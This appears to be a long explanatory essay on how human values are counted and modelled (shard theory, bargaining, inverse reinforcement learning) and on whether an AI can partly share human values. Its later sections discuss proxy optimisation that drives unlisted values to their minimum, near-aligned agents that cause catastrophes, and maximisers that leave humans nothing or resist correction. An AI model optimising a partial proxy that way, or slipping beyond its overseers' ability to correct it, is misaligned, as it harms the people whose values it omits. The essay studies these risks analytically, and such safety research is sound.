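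Some evidence suggests that words alone can shift motivation. Fishbach and Woolley cite a study in which children aged three to five ate fewer carrots or crackers after hearing that these would help them read or count. In another, diners took almost 30% fewer turnips when the label said "Healthy Choice" instead of describing a honey and balsamic glaze. The Cardiff students' rankings also shifted after they wrote down reasons for one set of values. But in all these cases someone else supplied the idea, and one meal or one session can't show that a lasting boundary formed.

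People can also misjudge their own motives when they stop to think about them. In a working paper by Fishbach and Woolley, online workers expected to enjoy a task less if it paid a bonus, but those who got the bonus enjoyed it more. Rigoli (2021) writes in *The psychology of ultimate values* that it is still an open question which processes form people's most abstract values.

Devaluation, the test that experimenters used on rats' food rewards, could help show whether reflection has merged a person's values. Suppose silk pillows become so cheap that they no longer impress anyone. If the vain man has merged his tastes into a concern for status, he should lose interest in the pillows and keep his yacht. If he goes on buying them, he still likes the pillows themselves, even if he now calls that liking a concern for status.

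A longer experiment could test whether practice makes the difference. Researchers could ask volunteers to find a principle behind several of their likings, then have half act on it for months while the rest only reread it. If Ruthenis's original account is right, devaluing what the likings have in common should weaken them all together in the first group and leave them mostly unchanged in the second.

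## How does the way values are counted change a model of them?

People can merge or split their values by thinking about them, but anyone who models a person's motivation also has to decide how many values to include. In some models this choice only affects how the model is written down, but in others, splitting one value into two changes what the model predicts the person will do, even though nothing about her has changed.

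### When the list makes no difference

Two lists of the child's values can be interchangeable, like the food and water values in the earlier example and their sum and difference. Suppose a glass of juice is worth 2 points to her and a glass of soda 1. One modeller lists her values as juice and soda, and another lists them as sweet drinks in general and juice as opposed to soda. Both describe her choices exactly, because

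2·juice + 1·soda = 1.5·(juice + soda) + 0.5·(juice − soda).

The lists stop being interchangeable once her tastes change. If a bad can of soda lowers her score for soda from 1 to −1, the first modeller changes one number, while the second has to change both, to 0.5 and 1.5. There is good reason to prefer the first list if most events in her life change one number on it but several on the second.

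Other ways of combining values are more sensitive to the list. Suppose the strongest bid wins outright, as in the lamprey. If the bids are 0.3 for juice, 0.3 for soda and 0.4 for friendship, friendship wins. But if juice and soda are counted as one value, sweet drinks, with a bid of 0.6, sweet drinks win. Two similar candidates can lose an election in the same way, by splitting the vote.

### Shards that negotiate

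Udell thinks large shards bargain with one another. In *Shard Theory*, he describes the smallest shards as little more than triggered routines, but expects large ones to become clever enough to scheme against one another. His example is a student who turns down her best offer from a law school because she's afraid it would make her more egotistical, although the salary would serve her other goals. On his account, life there would repeatedly reward her egotistical shard, so her other shards keep her away while they still have a veto. He gives much the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin, however rewarding it would be.

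Shards can also negotiate badly. Someone who alternates between avoiding bars and binge drinking may have a coalition of shards that keeps his alcohol shard inactive by steering him away from anything related to alcohol. When something reminds him of alcohol anyway, the alcohol shard controls his behavior and he binges.

Udell regards shards as terms in a *utility function*, which ranks all possible states of the world. This function is far too big for a brain to store, so the brain keeps only a few rough pieces of it. He argues that if the shards negotiated perfectly, the person would act roughly as if she were maximising a blend of them.

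The list of values can matter here, although it didn't for the earlier weighted sum. The blend seems to be a weighted sum too, but the negotiation sets its weights, and these can depend on how many parties take part.

### One party or two

The standard solution to bargaining problems comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. If the talks fail, each party *i* gets a payoff dᵢ. Under a deal, it gets uᵢ. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal that maximises the product of the gains,

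(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…

A product is zero if any factor is zero, so every party gains something whenever a deal exists that benefits them all. The solution also doesn't depend on the units each party uses to measure its payoff, because doubling one party's numbers doubles the product for every deal.

Suppose a model treats the child's values for sweet drinks and friendship as two parties bargaining over an hour of the child's time. Each party wants as much of the hour as possible and gets nothing if they fail to agree. The agreement maximizes the product of their shares. If sweet drinks get a share *s*, the product is s(1 − s), which is largest when s is 1/2, so each gets 30 minutes. If the model instead counts juice and soda as separate parties, the product of the three shares is largest when each is 1/3. Sweet drinks then get 2/3 of the hour, or 40 minutes, although the child likes them no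 more than before.

This happens even if the juice and soda parties have the same aim. If both care only about the total time *s* for sweet drinks, the product is *s*²(1 − *s*), which is also largest at *s* = 2/3.

Weights can correct the result. The weighted version of Nash's solution raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. When the parties divide an hour like this and the weights add up to 1, each party gets a share equal to its weight. If sweet drinks have a weight of 1/2 and that weight is split equally between juice and soda, the two together get 30 minutes again.

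This correction isn't always enough, because one activity can serve several values. Suppose the child can divide the hour between drinking juice alone at home and drinking soda at a party with her friends. If sweet drinks count as one value, they do equally well in either place, so only friendship affects her choice and she spends all 60 minutes at the party. If juice and soda bargain as separate values, juice gains only while she's at home. With equal weights, she spends 40 minutes at the party. With weights of 1/4 for juice, 1/4 for soda and 1/2 for friendship, she spends 45 minutes there, still less than 60.

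So the split added another party to the negotiation and also introduced the assumption that soda can't satisfy the juice shard. That assumption about the child could be wrong.

### Where the weights could come from

A version of this problem occurs in bargaining between people. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can do worse by bargaining as a group than by bargaining alone. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) reports one explanation, that the members of a group exchange several "rights to talk" for a single one. *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions* (Upmann and Müller, 2013) models two groups of workers who can form one union or two, and finds that at least one group benefits from resisting a merger.

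Vidal-Puga's remedy is to make a group's chance of proposing the deal proportional to its number of members. In one of his examples, two traders expect 109/96 each if they bargain separately against a third. As a group, they expect only 108/96 each under the usual rule, but 112/96 under his. Even under the usual rule, each of the two gains 1/32 by joining forces when all the traders have the same information.

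Weighting a group by its size works only if someone can count its members. Suppose two people can split a payoff of 1 if they both agree, and one of them brings a partner who contributes nothing. Vidal-Puga's formula gives the pair 2/3 instead of 1/2. He accepts that such a partner can have bargaining power, which may be reasonable for people, who are easy to count. But a modeller can divide a shard into as many parts as she likes, so she could give it almost any influence.

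Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the decision as bargaining among parts of the person, each committed to a different theory. If every theory had one vote, splitting utilitarianism into two versions could double its influence. Their model avoids this by basing each theory's bargaining power on the person's *credence*, or degree of belief, in it. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, likewise discusses dividing a person's resources among theories in proportion to her credences.

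Credences solve the counting problem because they are probabilities. If someone is 50% confident in utilitarianism and we divide it into two versions, they might be 30% confident in one and 20% in the other, but the total stays at 50%. Shards have no obvious equivalent, since the child's desire for soda isn't a degree of belief.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a possible source of weights, an idea it attributes to Turner. Shards that understand one another might agree on a "values handshake" and divide the future according to each shard's chance of winning if they fought. But if a shard is subdivided, its parts' chances don't have to add up to its own. In the lamprey example, sweet drinks were certain to win as a single bidder, but juice and soda had no chance when they bid separately.

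### Inferring values from what people do

A programme that learns someone's values has to work backwards from her behavior. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it looks for a reward function, meaning a score for each situation or action, that would make sense of what she does. Researchers often choose a list of features in advance and let the programme find their weights:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φᵢ measures how much of feature *i* an option has, and wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. Many methods also assume she is *noisily rational*, meaning her chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(R). If R is 1 point higher for soda than for juice, she picks soda about 73% of the time.

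The programme can infer only values that can be described using the features it is given. Suppose the child always prefers soda at a party to still juice at home. If the researchers listed only sweetness and fizz, the programme will probably infer that she likes fizz. If they also listed the presence of friends, it can't distinguish a liking for fizz from a liking for company without data on her drinking soda at home or juice at a party.

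The number of items on the list also matters. Suppose the weights are positive and add up to 1, and the programme starts with every combination of weights equally likely. If the list is sweet drinks and friendship, the expected weight of sweet drinks is 1/2. Splitting sweet drinks into juice and soda raises their combined expected weight to 2/3. Plenty of data would correct this starting point, but with little data the programme would overestimate her interest in sweet drinks because an engineer used two words for them.

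### Preferences and mistakes

De Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) that a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how far this ambiguity goes in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. They also assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

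Even then, any reward function fits her behavior if it is paired with the right planner. For example, all four rows of this table describe a child who drinks juice at breakfast and soda at parties.

| What she prefers | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Juice at breakfast, soda at parties | Takes what she prefers |
| Juice everywhere | Takes what she prefers at home, but copies her friends at parties |
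| Soda at breakfast, juice at parties | Always takes what she prefers less |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |

In the first row she has two preferences tied to different occasions, in the second she has one, and in the last she has none. The number of values therefore depends on which of her actions the observer regards as mistakes, and watching her for longer won't help determine it.

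Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this sort of ambiguity can't be resolved here by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The fixed routine needs little more than a description of what the child does. The third row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both her preferences and her way of choosing. A sensible account of her biases contains more information than either her behavior or the routine, so it tends to be longer. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a sufficiently strange language could make the sensible account the shortest.

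Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they seem to share many of these assumptions. Recordings from the child's brain could help show whether she compares the drinks or follows a routine, but someone would still have to decide whether copying her friends is a mistake or a sign that she values their company.

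### What newer methods take for granted

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) deals with these difficulties largely by assumption. Its method starts from a finite, predefined list of value labels. It learns from experts how well each option serves each value, then from a person's choices how much weight she gives each value. It assumes that everyone understands the labels in much the same way, that people choose rationally, and that nobody gives a value negative weight.

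They illustrate it with a traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She takes the motorway, although it's worse for the value she cares about more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such totals depend on the units. If someone measured time in units a tenth as long and kept the same weights, the totals would be −38 for the city and −43.2 for the motorway, so in the model she would drive through the city instead. "Twice as important" therefore means little unless the modeller also states the units.

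Because the method doesn't allow negative weights, the choice of list also matters for a weighted sum. Suppose another child scores juice at 1 and soda at 2. If the list is juice and soda, her weights are 1 and 2. If the list is instead "sweet drinks in general" and "juice as opposed to soda", her weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the method doesn't allow the second.

Assuming that everyone understands the labels the same way hides another decision about where to draw boundaries. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal division of work in another. A modeller could treat these as two values or as one value that people interpret differently. The method could be tested without settling such questions because its two test cases, firefighting and route choice, were simulations. Even so, correlations between the values in the route-choice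 simulation made it harder to learn how much each one mattered.

de Font-Reaulx asks how a machine could learn values that a person has never had a chance to show. His example is that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. Statistics about other people may be enough for predicting which music someone will like, but they are less reliable for very personal situations and can't cover events that have never happened. He argues that a machine could instead infer some values from others, because people want many things as a means to something else.

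His formula for the total value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is how much the person values *o* for itself. The impact term is the difference that *o* makes, in her view, to the expected value of each further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks that a vaccination lowers her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccination has an impact of −1 − (−3) = 2. If she doesn't value it for itself, its total value is also 2.

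A list of Miriam's values that included both "being vaccinated" and "not having the flu" as basic values could count the same benefit twice. It would give vaccination 2 points for itself and another 2 for preventing flu. A machine using this list might even vaccinate Miriam after she had become immune. Recording why she values each thing, rather than only a score, avoids this.

However, a machine can separate r(o) from the impact only if it has information about Miriam's beliefs. If she thought the vaccine was useless and still valued having it at 2, the same score would describe a separate value. A person's past reasons can also be misleading. Allport's banker first went to sea for the wages, but a machine that still used the wages to explain his love of the sea would predict that a pay cheque would satisfy him.

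### What counts as a shard?

Shard theory was meant to describe how values form without relying on a ready-made list, but it also has trouble defining its units. Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, complained in December 2022 that it had neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding shards in an agent. He didn't know how he would identify them in a neural network, or even in himself. He also noted that the theory didn't specify how much weight each shard has or how their bids combine. The lamprey and party examples show how much can depend on these details.

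Chan suggested building a formal model, even a very simple one, and looking for shards in small trained networks. In the mouse and cheese experiments, researchers looked for shards in such a network and found influences they could partly control separately. They didn't produce a rule for deciding how many shards the network had.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* similarly argues that "shard" is a name for certain sets of computations that were useful for getting reward, and that a name doesn't predict anything by itself. The definition also leaves out learned influences that were never useful, such as the baby's random kick.

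The same essay nearly gives a rule for counting shards when it compares what an agent learns to a forest. Actions that lead directly to a reward form the trunk of a tree, and actions that lead to those actions form its branches. Each tree would be one shard. But branches can belong to more than one tree, as with the child's walk to her grandmother's kitchen. The rule also doesn't specify how similar two rewards must be to share a trunk.

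Pope and Turner partly anticipated the worry that their theory could explain anything. In their original essay, they consider the invented claim that people become timid near tall sunflowers and are therefore easier to sell things to. Shard theory could explain this only if past rewards had strengthened timid behavior around sunflowers. Most people have no such history, so the theory implies that the claim is false.

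This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory rules nothing out, but it is a weak test of the theory because almost any theory of learning would rule out the same claim. It also doesn't answer Chan's complaint about definitions, since a theory can rule out a sunflower shard without settling whether juice and soda belong to one shard or two.

### Why people can't list all their values

Pope and Turner also use the context-dependence of shards to explain why people can't give a complete list of what they value. Someone who writes down a moral theory at her desk describes the shards that are active there. In another situation, different shards become active, and one of the theory's implications strikes her as absurd. Critics can therefore usually find a counterexample to a simple statement of what people care about.

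This is plausible, and it predicts that people will give different lists in different situations. Asking the child at breakfast, at a party and after a quarrel with a friend should uncover more of her values than asking three times at breakfast. But other explanations predict the same thing. She may remember her values better when something reminds her of them.

A complete list may also be impossible because the number of values may have no limit. De Font-Reaulx defines a value as an outcome together with how the person would judge it if she encountered it, so she has as many values as there are outcomes she cares about. Someone can always describe an outcome more finely. "No scorpion in the bedroom" could become "no scorpion under the pillow" and "no scorpion in the slippers". The list could go on forever even if a few simple concerns, such as staying healthy, explained every item on it.

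### What a model has to specify instead

If the number of values a person has isn't a basic fact about her, a model of how values form can't start from that number. It has to start from smaller influences on her decisions, and specify which situations activate each one and how much a reward or disappointment that changes one also changes the others. In the toy calculation, the breadth of generalisation set how much the others changed. If Pope's continuous distribution over values replaces a list of separate values, the model must define what the density measures and how it affects her choices.

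Next, the model needs a rule that turns the active influences into one action. If that rule uses weights, the modeller should explain where they come from and how they change when someone splits a value. The modeller also has to state which actions count as mistakes, because otherwise the child who copies her friends could be described as having either one value or two.

A modeller can test how much her list of values matters by changing it and running the model again. If the predictions change, she should look for the assumption that changed them. In the party example, the three versions of the model predicted that the child would spend 60, 40 or 45 minutes there. An experimenter could give the child the hour and time how long she stays at the party, preferably on several afternoons. If she always stays to the end, she probably accepts soda as a substitute for juice, and the modeller has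 little reason to include juice as a separate value in the bargaining.

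## Can a machine share human values in part?

If nobody can write a complete list of what people value, a machine that learns human values will get some of them wrong. A machine that got nine-tenths of them right might bring about a future nine-tenths as good, or the missing tenth might ruin that future entirely.

### A future without boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gives the bleaker answer in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with almost all human values but no dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. He also imagines a mind that seeks the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It would feel as if it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without doing either.

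Yudkowsky doesn't expect intelligence alone to give a machine the human desire for novelty. Someone who only wants good dinners should try several restaurants and then keep going back to the best one. He thinks most possible machines would explore in this limited way and then stop. People also want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a quirk of human evolution.

Yudkowsky claims that leaving out a human value would be fatal in more than one case, though not in every case. Similarly, leaving the flour out of a cake ruins it, while leaving out the vanilla only makes it slightly worse. Suppose novelty and everything else we value each get a score from 0 to 1. If the value of the future is the sum of the two scores, losing novelty removes at most half of the maximum value. If it is their product, a zero for novelty makes the whole future worthless. Yudkowsky's argument needs some human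 values to combine more like a product. This is plausible for boredom, since even a wonderful evening seems to lose most of its worth if it repeats forever. But how values combine has nothing to do with whether the boundaries between them are sharp.

The argument also depends on the kind of machine. Yudkowsky has in mind *expected utility maximisers*, which always choose the action with the highest average score by their own standard, weighting each possible result by its probability. One reader of the essay agreed that such a machine would probably make the universe dull, but thought it would need an overwhelming advantage over everyone else to pursue one goal so relentlessly.

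### Bunnies in one part of the galaxy, spiders in another

Pope thinks values are far less fragile than this. A machine's values are very unlikely to match a person's exactly, but if both have continuous distributions over values, the two can overlap to varying degrees. One small error then needn't leave the future without any value. Pope wants as much overlap as possible, but he thinks an imperfect copy would still be worth having and much easier to produce than a near-perfect one.

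Turner asks readers to imagine a version of themselves who grew up with the inborn rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He expects the two versions would mostly get along. They could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with bunnies and another with spiders, and neither would want to cover all of it with a single favourite thing. He thinks human values are a compromise among many fairly simple circuits, and that the outcome stays acceptable even if the circuits' relative strengths change somewhat.

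The example tests an easy case, because the spider lover still gets bored, keeps promises and cares whether others are suffering. Yudkowsky could accept that swapping two kinds of animal is a survivable mistake. A harder test would be a version of the reader who never tired of anything, or who didn't mind whether anyone was conscious.

Both sides also need a reason to make the bargain. A machine that could take the whole galaxy without a bargain gains nothing from making one, unless it already cares about the other party or about fairness.

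Another reader worried that similar conditions could produce sets of values that look alike in behavior but diverge when someone maximises them. Turner replied that he and Pope wanted a theory of how human values form that would identify which parts of the process a machine has to copy. They weren't proposing to rerun evolution and hope it worked. He conceded that this leaves open how anyone would know the theory was right.

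### Small errors in many dimensions

A commenter raised a mathematical objection to Pope's picture. Each value in it is a whole function, so the space of values has a great many dimensions, and a machine's values could be only slightly off in each dimension yet barely overlap with human values.

The *Bhattacharyya coefficient* is one common measure of overlap. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. For two normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1 in each of *n* independent dimensions, shifted by *d* in every dimension, it equals

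exp(−nd²/8).

The total distance between their centres is d√n.

| Shift in each dimension | Dimensions | Total shift | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

In the second row, an error that hardly matters in one dimension almost eliminates the overlap when it occurs in each of 100. The third row also has 100 dimensions, but the total error stays at 0.5 and the overlap doesn't change. The objection therefore depends on whether the total error grows with the number of dimensions.

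Small errors on many dimensions may not reduce the overlap much, because the dimensions needn't be independent. Suppose each pair of the 100 dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, as likings for various sweet drinks might. If the machine is 0.5 too high on all of them, the overlap is 0.94, since it has made roughly one mistake, about sweet drinks in general. If it is 0.5 too high on half of them and 0.5 too low on the other half, the overlap is only 0.002. Giving the drinks more names changes neither figure, because relabeling the space doesn't affect the overlap.

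Broad generalisation should help here, because it spreads a mistake about one drink to similar drinks instead of producing a separate mistake for each. But a machine that learned honesty, friendship and fairness from different examples could get each wrong in a different way. We can't tell from the calculation which case is more realistic.

Pope agreed that overlap is difficult when there are many dimensions, but replied that making two continuous distributions overlap is nearly always easier than making two sets of separate points coincide. He is right, but separate points almost never coincide exactly, so making distributions overlap can be easier and still be very hard.

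### What happens to the things a machine leaves out

The overlap between a machine's values and a person's does not describe how the machine behaves. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that has and optimises for only part of a person's values. In their model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the machine's score, or *proxy*, includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

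In their example, a system recommends videos or posts, and its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four values, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

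Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, the highest possible. But the system keeps shifting resources after that. If no attribute can fall below 0, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

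Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum there. If one were not, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its own score.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising a proxy can do unlimited harm. The first is *compactness*, which roughly means that, for any chosen level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either infeasible or brings utility below that level. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough. Given compactness, for any level of utility, however terrible, there is a threshold such that, if an omitted attribute can fall below it, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or lower. The theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute and rises with each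 attribute it includes, whatever method the machine uses to optimise it.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth shows that the result of giving a machine only some of a person's values depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In his example, a person values happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the machine maximises happiness alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, happiness and total utility both end at about 4.25. That is worse for someone who started with 3 of each, but slightly better for someone who started with 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −100, the machine would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and total utility would be about −96.

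Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. Optimising a proxy can do similar damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem therefore does not prove that an incomplete machine will do harm, or fully explain when it would.

The model requires only that the attributes be separable in the world, not that anyone hold them as separate values. The child who always had juice in her grandmother's kitchen might have one blended liking for the drink, the room and the company, but a machine that measured only juice could still have cartons delivered to an empty house. Two sharply distinct values would be safe from this if it were impossible to satisfy one without the other. So blurred boundaries between human values don't protect against a machine that measures only some of what people value.

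Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do find ways to benefit from a machine whose goal is incomplete. If it keeps every omitted attribute where it was, gains on its own score can be real gains, though it is hard to prevent side effects on things nobody listed. People could also update the proxy at regular intervals to cover the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. In the example, a little extra spent on revenue at the start adds seven times as much utility as the same amount spent on diversity, so the designer's choice is right at first, but it stops being right when all four attributes reach 5. Updating the proxy works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal. People can no longer correct a machine in these ways once it is replaying one experience forever.

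### Agreeing about almost everything

A machine that omits no human value can still cause a disaster. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People most want both trains to go straight on. One turn causes a delay, and two cause a crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
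|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but still causes the crash. If people consider no outcome perfect, as here, a test rules out all such agents only if it allows no disagreement. Twenty switches produce more than a million outcomes, and a mistake about one of them could be enough to cause a crash.

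Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous values. However strict the test, some continuous value function passes it and still leads to the worst outcome, because the function can have a very thin spike at the state people like least. Continuity alone therefore doesn't solve the problem.

In their third model, the agent cares about every attribute people care about but trades them off differently. A restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many bad meals as possible. Such an agent still ends up at a point where it can't improve one attribute without reducing another, so how bad the outcome can be depends on the worst such point.

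These results show that disastrous agents can exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how often training produces each value function.

A low overlap can also make a machine's errors look more harmful than they are. Suppose a person gives each of 100 attributes a weight of 1, while the machine gives half of them a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. Errors of this size, 0.5 in each of 100 dimensions, reduced the overlap to 0.04 when the dimensions were independent. But if the sum of the squares of the attributes has a fixed limit, as in the recommendation example, the state the machine ranks highest is still worth 89% of the maximum to the person. Under such a limit, many moderate errors about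 trade-offs do less damage than a single very large one.

How hard a system optimises also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system's goal will differ from what its developers intended, even if they specify it well. The system might act roughly as intended in many situations and fail badly only when it optimises hard. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. The railway agent would still often choose the crash, because it has only four outcomes to choose from, but a quantilizer would rarely pick a single overrated outcome from among millions of ordinary good ones.

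### A small share of a large universe

Pope suggests that even a small amount of overlap might be enough for people to survive. If a system divides its resources roughly in proportion to the weight of each of its values, it would give some resources to values that favour humans, even if their weight was tiny. The universe is large, and keeping some humans alive takes relatively few resources. For example, a millionth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is 100,000 stars.

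But proportional division is an assumption, and a maximiser might divide its resources differently. Suppose it has one value that favours humans and another that doesn't, and it splits its resources between them to maximise the weighted sum of how well each is served. The human share then depends on how quickly extra resources stop being useful.

| Weight of the value that favours humans | Benefit grows with the logarithm of resources | Benefit grows with their square root | Benefit grows in proportion |
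|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Pope's proportional rule corresponds to the logarithmic column. If each extra unit of resources is as useful as the one before, all the resources go to the value with more weight. Even a fair share may not help if pursuing the other value undermines it, for instance if using the rest of the galaxy makes the Earth uninhabitable.

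The weights may also change when the system thinks about its values. A commenter pointed out that after a lot of moral philosophy, its values may end up quite different from the ones it started with. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet some now want to maximise happiness everywhere. Pope says that a system that cares almost entirely about paperclips would only refine its idea of the ideal paperclip. That seems right for such an extreme case, but less reassuring for a system with many values in rough balance.

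### Soares on diamonds

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, develops this worry in his criticism of shard theory. He focuses on Turner's plan to train an AI to value diamonds, a much simpler goal than human values.

Soares expects the plan to go wrong well before any reflection. A robot that trains only on diamonds never learns to think well. If its trainers give it harder tasks, the rewards also strengthen goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any interest in diamonds it acquires might be partly an interest in glittering things, in stones with a certain cut, or in being *near* diamonds.

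He then argues that the result depends heavily on how the system resolves conflicts between these shards. Many people couldn't bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one after another, but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care about people she can't see, or to care less about the ones she can. People don't necessarily resolve such conflicts in favor of the stronger feeling. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease.

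This is a serious problem for the proportional rule, because the starting weights may be a poor guide to the final shares. Similarly, in Ruthenis's example of the woman and the spiders, the order of events determined which of her reactions prevailed. But an outcome can be hard to predict without being bad. Soares also thinks the system would probably fill the universe with something that isn't quite diamond, but this further assumes that the system ends up maximising whatever its shards turn into.

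Soares and Turner also disagree about what would count as success. Soares points out that the original diamond problem asked how to build a machine that definitely pursues one simple target, so a machine that made some diamonds along with many other things wouldn't solve it. For someone who wants human values to have some influence on the future, that partial result might be worth a lot.

### Where blurred boundaries help and where they hurt

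Blurred boundaries do support one part of Pope's reply. If a person's values have no exact boundaries and change with the situation, her values this week wouldn't exactly match her values last week. Exact agreement is then the wrong test of whether a machine shares her values, and resemblance has to be a matter of degree.

Even if a machine can share human values in part, we can't infer how good a future a given degree of resemblance would produce. Yudkowsky could restate his argument without treating values as discrete by describing a machine whose whole distribution gives novelty too little weight. Whether that ruined the future would depend on how novelty combines with other goods, how hard the machine optimised, and whether anyone could correct it. Pope's optimism also depends on these facts.

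Blurred boundaries may make a machine's task harder in one respect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine that learns from human choices, which reflect both what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. In the paper's example, confusing the two even slightly causes severe misalignment. If means shade into ends, as Ngo thinks, there may be no sharp distinction for the machine to learn.

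If alignment comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. The child's parents might happily use a machine that ignored her taste for fizz, but the child might object. People's values also differ, so even a perfect copy of one person's values might produce a future that her neighbour would hate.

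It might be extremely difficult to prove mathematically how bad partial alignment would be. Kovarik (2024) takes no position on whether pursuing imperfect goals hard enough would lead to human extinction. The paper identifies several conditions that a mathematical model must meet to be informative about particular arguments for that claim, and each seems to make the model considerably more complex.

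Small experiments could still help. One of Turner's readers wondered about running a simulated evolution twice and checking how much the inhabitants of the first world approved of the second, though he doubted this could be done usefully yet. A simpler experiment would train two copies of a game-playing agent, with the rewards for two objects, like the spiders and the bunnies, swapped in one copy. Researchers could then let each agent plan further and further ahead, and score its results by the other's rewards. If the scores levelled off, that would support Pope and Turner, at least for errors of this kind. If they rose at first and then collapsed, the result would match what happened with the recommendation system.
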